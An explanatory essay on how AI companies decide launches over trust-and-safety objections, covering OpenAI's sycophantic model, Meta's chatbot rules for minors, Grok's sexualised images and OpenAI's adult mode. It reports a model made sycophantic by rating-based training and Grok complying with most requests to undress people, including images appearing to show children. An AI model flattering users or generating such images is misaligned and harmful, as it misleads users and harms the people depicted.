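Before the launch, the new model had generally done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried it with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, began withdrawing it within days, and later called the launch "the wrong call".

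The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had started training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made it more agreeable. The test relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well.

These testers were model designers, so the case is only indirect evidence about trust and safety staff. But OpenAI also explained that the findings that could stop a launch at the time came mostly from tests of direct harm by malicious users. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, and it used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress. It has since promised to block launches over a model's behaviour or personality, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions. It didn't say who would decide whether those impressions were bad enough to block a launch.

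### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what staff and contractors should accept from the company's chatbots when building and training them. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, quotes a rule that let chatbots "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Another rule prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

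Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine but said the passages about children were erroneous and contrary to its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. If the passages were a mistake, several departments still approved them, perhaps because few people read 200 pages closely. An ethicist's approval is therefore weak evidence that anyone with safety expertise examined a particular rule.

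Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) cites emails and messages that New Mexico obtained for a lawsuit against Meta. It reports that in January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors. Sinha did not think this was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed.

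Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, apparently agreed too, and according to a message from that February, he also wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers. But a summary of a meeting that month recorded that he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to emphasise choice and "non-censorship". Staff lost the argument over parental controls. One employee wrote in March that they had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI managers had refused, "stating Mark decision".

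Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking" documents and said that even these showed Zuckerberg restricting explicit chatbots. The filing contains no messages by Zuckerberg, so the claim that he rejected parental controls is second-hand. The claim is better evidence of who had authority inside Meta, because the employee evidently treated a "Mark decision" as final. In January 2026, Meta withdrew its AI companions from teenagers until it could release a new version.

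### Grok and the safety team next door

Safety teams at Elon Musk's social network, X, had trouble working out which part of xAI to warn about the risks of its AI tools. xAI is also Musk's company, and its chatbot, Grok, is available on X. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in a Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, that X's safety teams repeatedly told managers that the tools could let people make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people.

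In December 2025 xAI built its image editor into X, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph. Early that month, three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok then generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. X's hash matching did little to help against newly made images.

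The Post did not identify who rejected the warnings. Its sources said that Musk was constantly at xAI's offices and promoted a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which counts how long people spend talking to Grok. A source also told CNN that Musk had pushed back against guardrails. These accounts are anonymous, but both suggest there was pressure against restricting Grok.

Musk and xAI did not answer the Post's detailed questions. In public, Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors, that Grok refuses to make anything illegal, and that xAI immediately fixes the problem when someone tricks it. His statements don't explain the images of adults. One worker on the image generator had often seen users ask Grok to "undress" someone, and estimated that it complied about 90% of the time.

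In January, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating such images wherever they were illegal, according to DW. The Post found that Americans could still make them in the separate Grok app. Months later, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the problem had continued. xAI did start recruiting more safety staff after the scandal.

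### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI banned erotica in 2021, when Steven Adler led its product safety team. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that OpenAI would allow it for verified adults. When critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the plan for ChatGPT's "adult mode", and the company dismissed her in early January 2026. OpenAI maintains that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports that Beiermeister called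 the allegation "absolutely false". The order of events is consistent with either retaliation or an unrelated complaint, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell which it was. Either way, colleagues with doubts of their own may have become more cautious about voicing them.

Like Beiermeister, the members of OpenAI's advisory board on well-being all opposed adult mode, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The company's age check misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so if the check had covered all of them, it would have misclassified about 12 million.

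OpenAI delayed its erotic ChatGPT feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from all three groups, so it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI would have listened to its staff if investors had been enthusiastic. Still, these objections succeeded before release, whereas Meta and X changed course only after journalists or users exposed the problem.

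### Adler's doubts

When Altman announced the return of erotica, he said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" among ChatGPT's users. Adler, who had left the company the year before, questioned in a New York Times essay whether the problems were "actually fixed", according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health*. In the version of the essay in DT Next, Adler wanted OpenAI to prove its claim and publish regular figures on mental health, perhaps quarterly. Adler also pointed out that a test for sycophancy would have cost less than $10 in computing power.

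By then OpenAI had introduced parental controls, made crisis hotlines easier to reach and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It was also sending some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which OpenAI had found followed safety guidelines more consistently. More than 170 clinicians had helped with this work, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating ChatGPT's.

OpenAI reported that clinicians who compared answers to difficult prompts found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. That is an improvement, but the new model would still have given roughly 50 to 60 bad answers for every 100 from GPT-4o. Clinicians also agreed with each other about an answer only 71% to 77% of the time. Adler's doubt was reasonable even if every figure was correct, because "mitigate" can mean just that a problem has become smaller, and OpenAI had not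 said how small it needed to be before erotica was safe to allow.

### Why staff rarely speak out

Current trust and safety staff seldom criticise their companies publicly, as Adler could after leaving OpenAI. When the journalist Casey Newton went to TrustCon, the profession's conference, in July 2025, he had waited more than half a year for one of its leaders to object publicly to the platforms' retreat from moderation, and none had. Workers there told his newsletter, Platformer, that they feared for their jobs if they spoke out and for their safety because of threats they received over their work. Some had never expected much of their companies. "The entire point of this industry is that nobody is supposed to see you," said Charlotte Willner, who runs the professional association behind the conference.

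Some workers were resisting quietly by resigning, doing the minimum, or finding subtle ways to thwart efforts to sideline their teams. Others took medical leave for burnout. Outsiders see little of this, so a lack of public protest isn't good evidence that staff agree with their employers. But some workers also told Newton that their jobs had hardly changed, because new child safety laws had forced their companies to pay attention to work such as checking ages and detecting grooming. A legal requirement can give staff a stronger argument than their own opinion, even if it also turns part of the job into compliance.

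Five months later, the US government gave some of them another reason to keep quiet. American technology companies use H-1B visas to hire skilled foreigners. Pamuk reported for Reuters that a State Department cable of 2 December told consular officers to check the CVs or LinkedIn profiles of H-1B applicants, and of relatives travelling with them, for work in fields such as content moderation, fact-checking, compliance and online safety. The cable also mentions trust and safety by name, according to Newser.

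Trust and safety work doesn't automatically disqualify a visa applicant. Under the cable, according to a copy of the Reuters story at LexisNexis, officers are to seek a refusal if they find that someone was "responsible for, or complicit in" censoring protected expression in the United States. Child abuse images aren't protected expression, so an engineer who built software to detect them shouldn't be refused for that work. But the engineer's job history could still lead to extra questions, and an officer might treat someone who had removed false claims about vaccines differently. The policy applies to all visa applicants, with closer scrutiny for H-1B applicants.

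*Trump's Visa Ban on Content Moderators Aids America's Adversaries* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) argues that the ban makes it easier for Russia, Iran and China to spread propaganda. The ban may also discourage foreign staff from publicly defending their work, since a visa officer could easily find a newspaper article with the applicant's name on it.

### Gates for catastrophic risks

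Unlike most trust and safety staff, catastrophic-risk teams have a published procedure that managers are supposed to follow before releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability that could cause severe harm, including biological and chemical ones. Staff test a model for these capabilities and report on its safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and recommends whether to release the model, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

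Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires regular reports on the catastrophic risks of its models. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and make decisions about releases. If they justify going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors' models already pose similar risks, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

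Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives its testers a veto, and both have loosened their rules. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now presents many of the strongest measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following them alone. It does promise to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

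The procedures still give staff some leverage. An Anthropic employee who thinks the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously. The company promises to investigate, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board quarterly on such reports. Executives who ignored a test result would have to defend that decision in a report that at least 200 colleagues could read in full.

Neither framework has a comparable gate for ordinary harms to users. Anthropic limits its scaling policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. An employee who thought Claude was making lonely people more isolated could raise the matter, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from voicing safety concerns. But the special reporting procedure wouldn't apply, because the company would not have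 broken its scaling policy.

OpenAI has gone some way towards covering trust and safety risks outside its main framework. It has promised to block launches over bad model behaviour, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. It has not published a score that a model must reach on those two tests. In May 2026 it introduced a second framework to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the risks this framework covers, which is closer to the scams and propaganda that trust and safety teams deal with.

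Trust and safety staff have some influence over catastrophic-risk decisions because Anthropic's protections against biological weapons depend partly on their work, and the company would have a harder time justifying a release if those protections failed. They don't have this leverage when they object to a chatbot that flirts with teenagers.

### Who should decide?

There are good reasons not to give trust and safety staff a general veto. Their rules can affect hundreds of millions of people who never elected them. Someone whose job is to prevent harm will probably hear more about users a chatbot hurt than about adults whose request for a love story it refused. Managers also have to consider those adults, privacy, and whether the product is useful. Specialists also make mistakes, and Meta's chief ethicist was among those who approved its chatbot rules.

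Like trust and safety staff, Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg are unelected, and they have more to gain from growth. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January 2026, at the height of the scandal, than in the same part of December. The free expression argument is also weaker when the company's own chatbot, rather than a user, generates the material, a distinction Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School drew in comments to Reuters.

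Trust and safety staff have no special authority on questions of values, such as whether adults should be able to have erotic conversations with a chatbot, but they can measure how often an age check mistakes a child for an adult. Executives could decide to allow erotica for adults, agree in advance not to launch it until the error rate falls below a published limit, and let trust and safety staff run the test. Someone would still have to choose the limit. At an error rate of 1%, the check could pass up to a million of ChatGPT's underage users as adults each week, and lowering the rate further might mean asking many more adults for identification.
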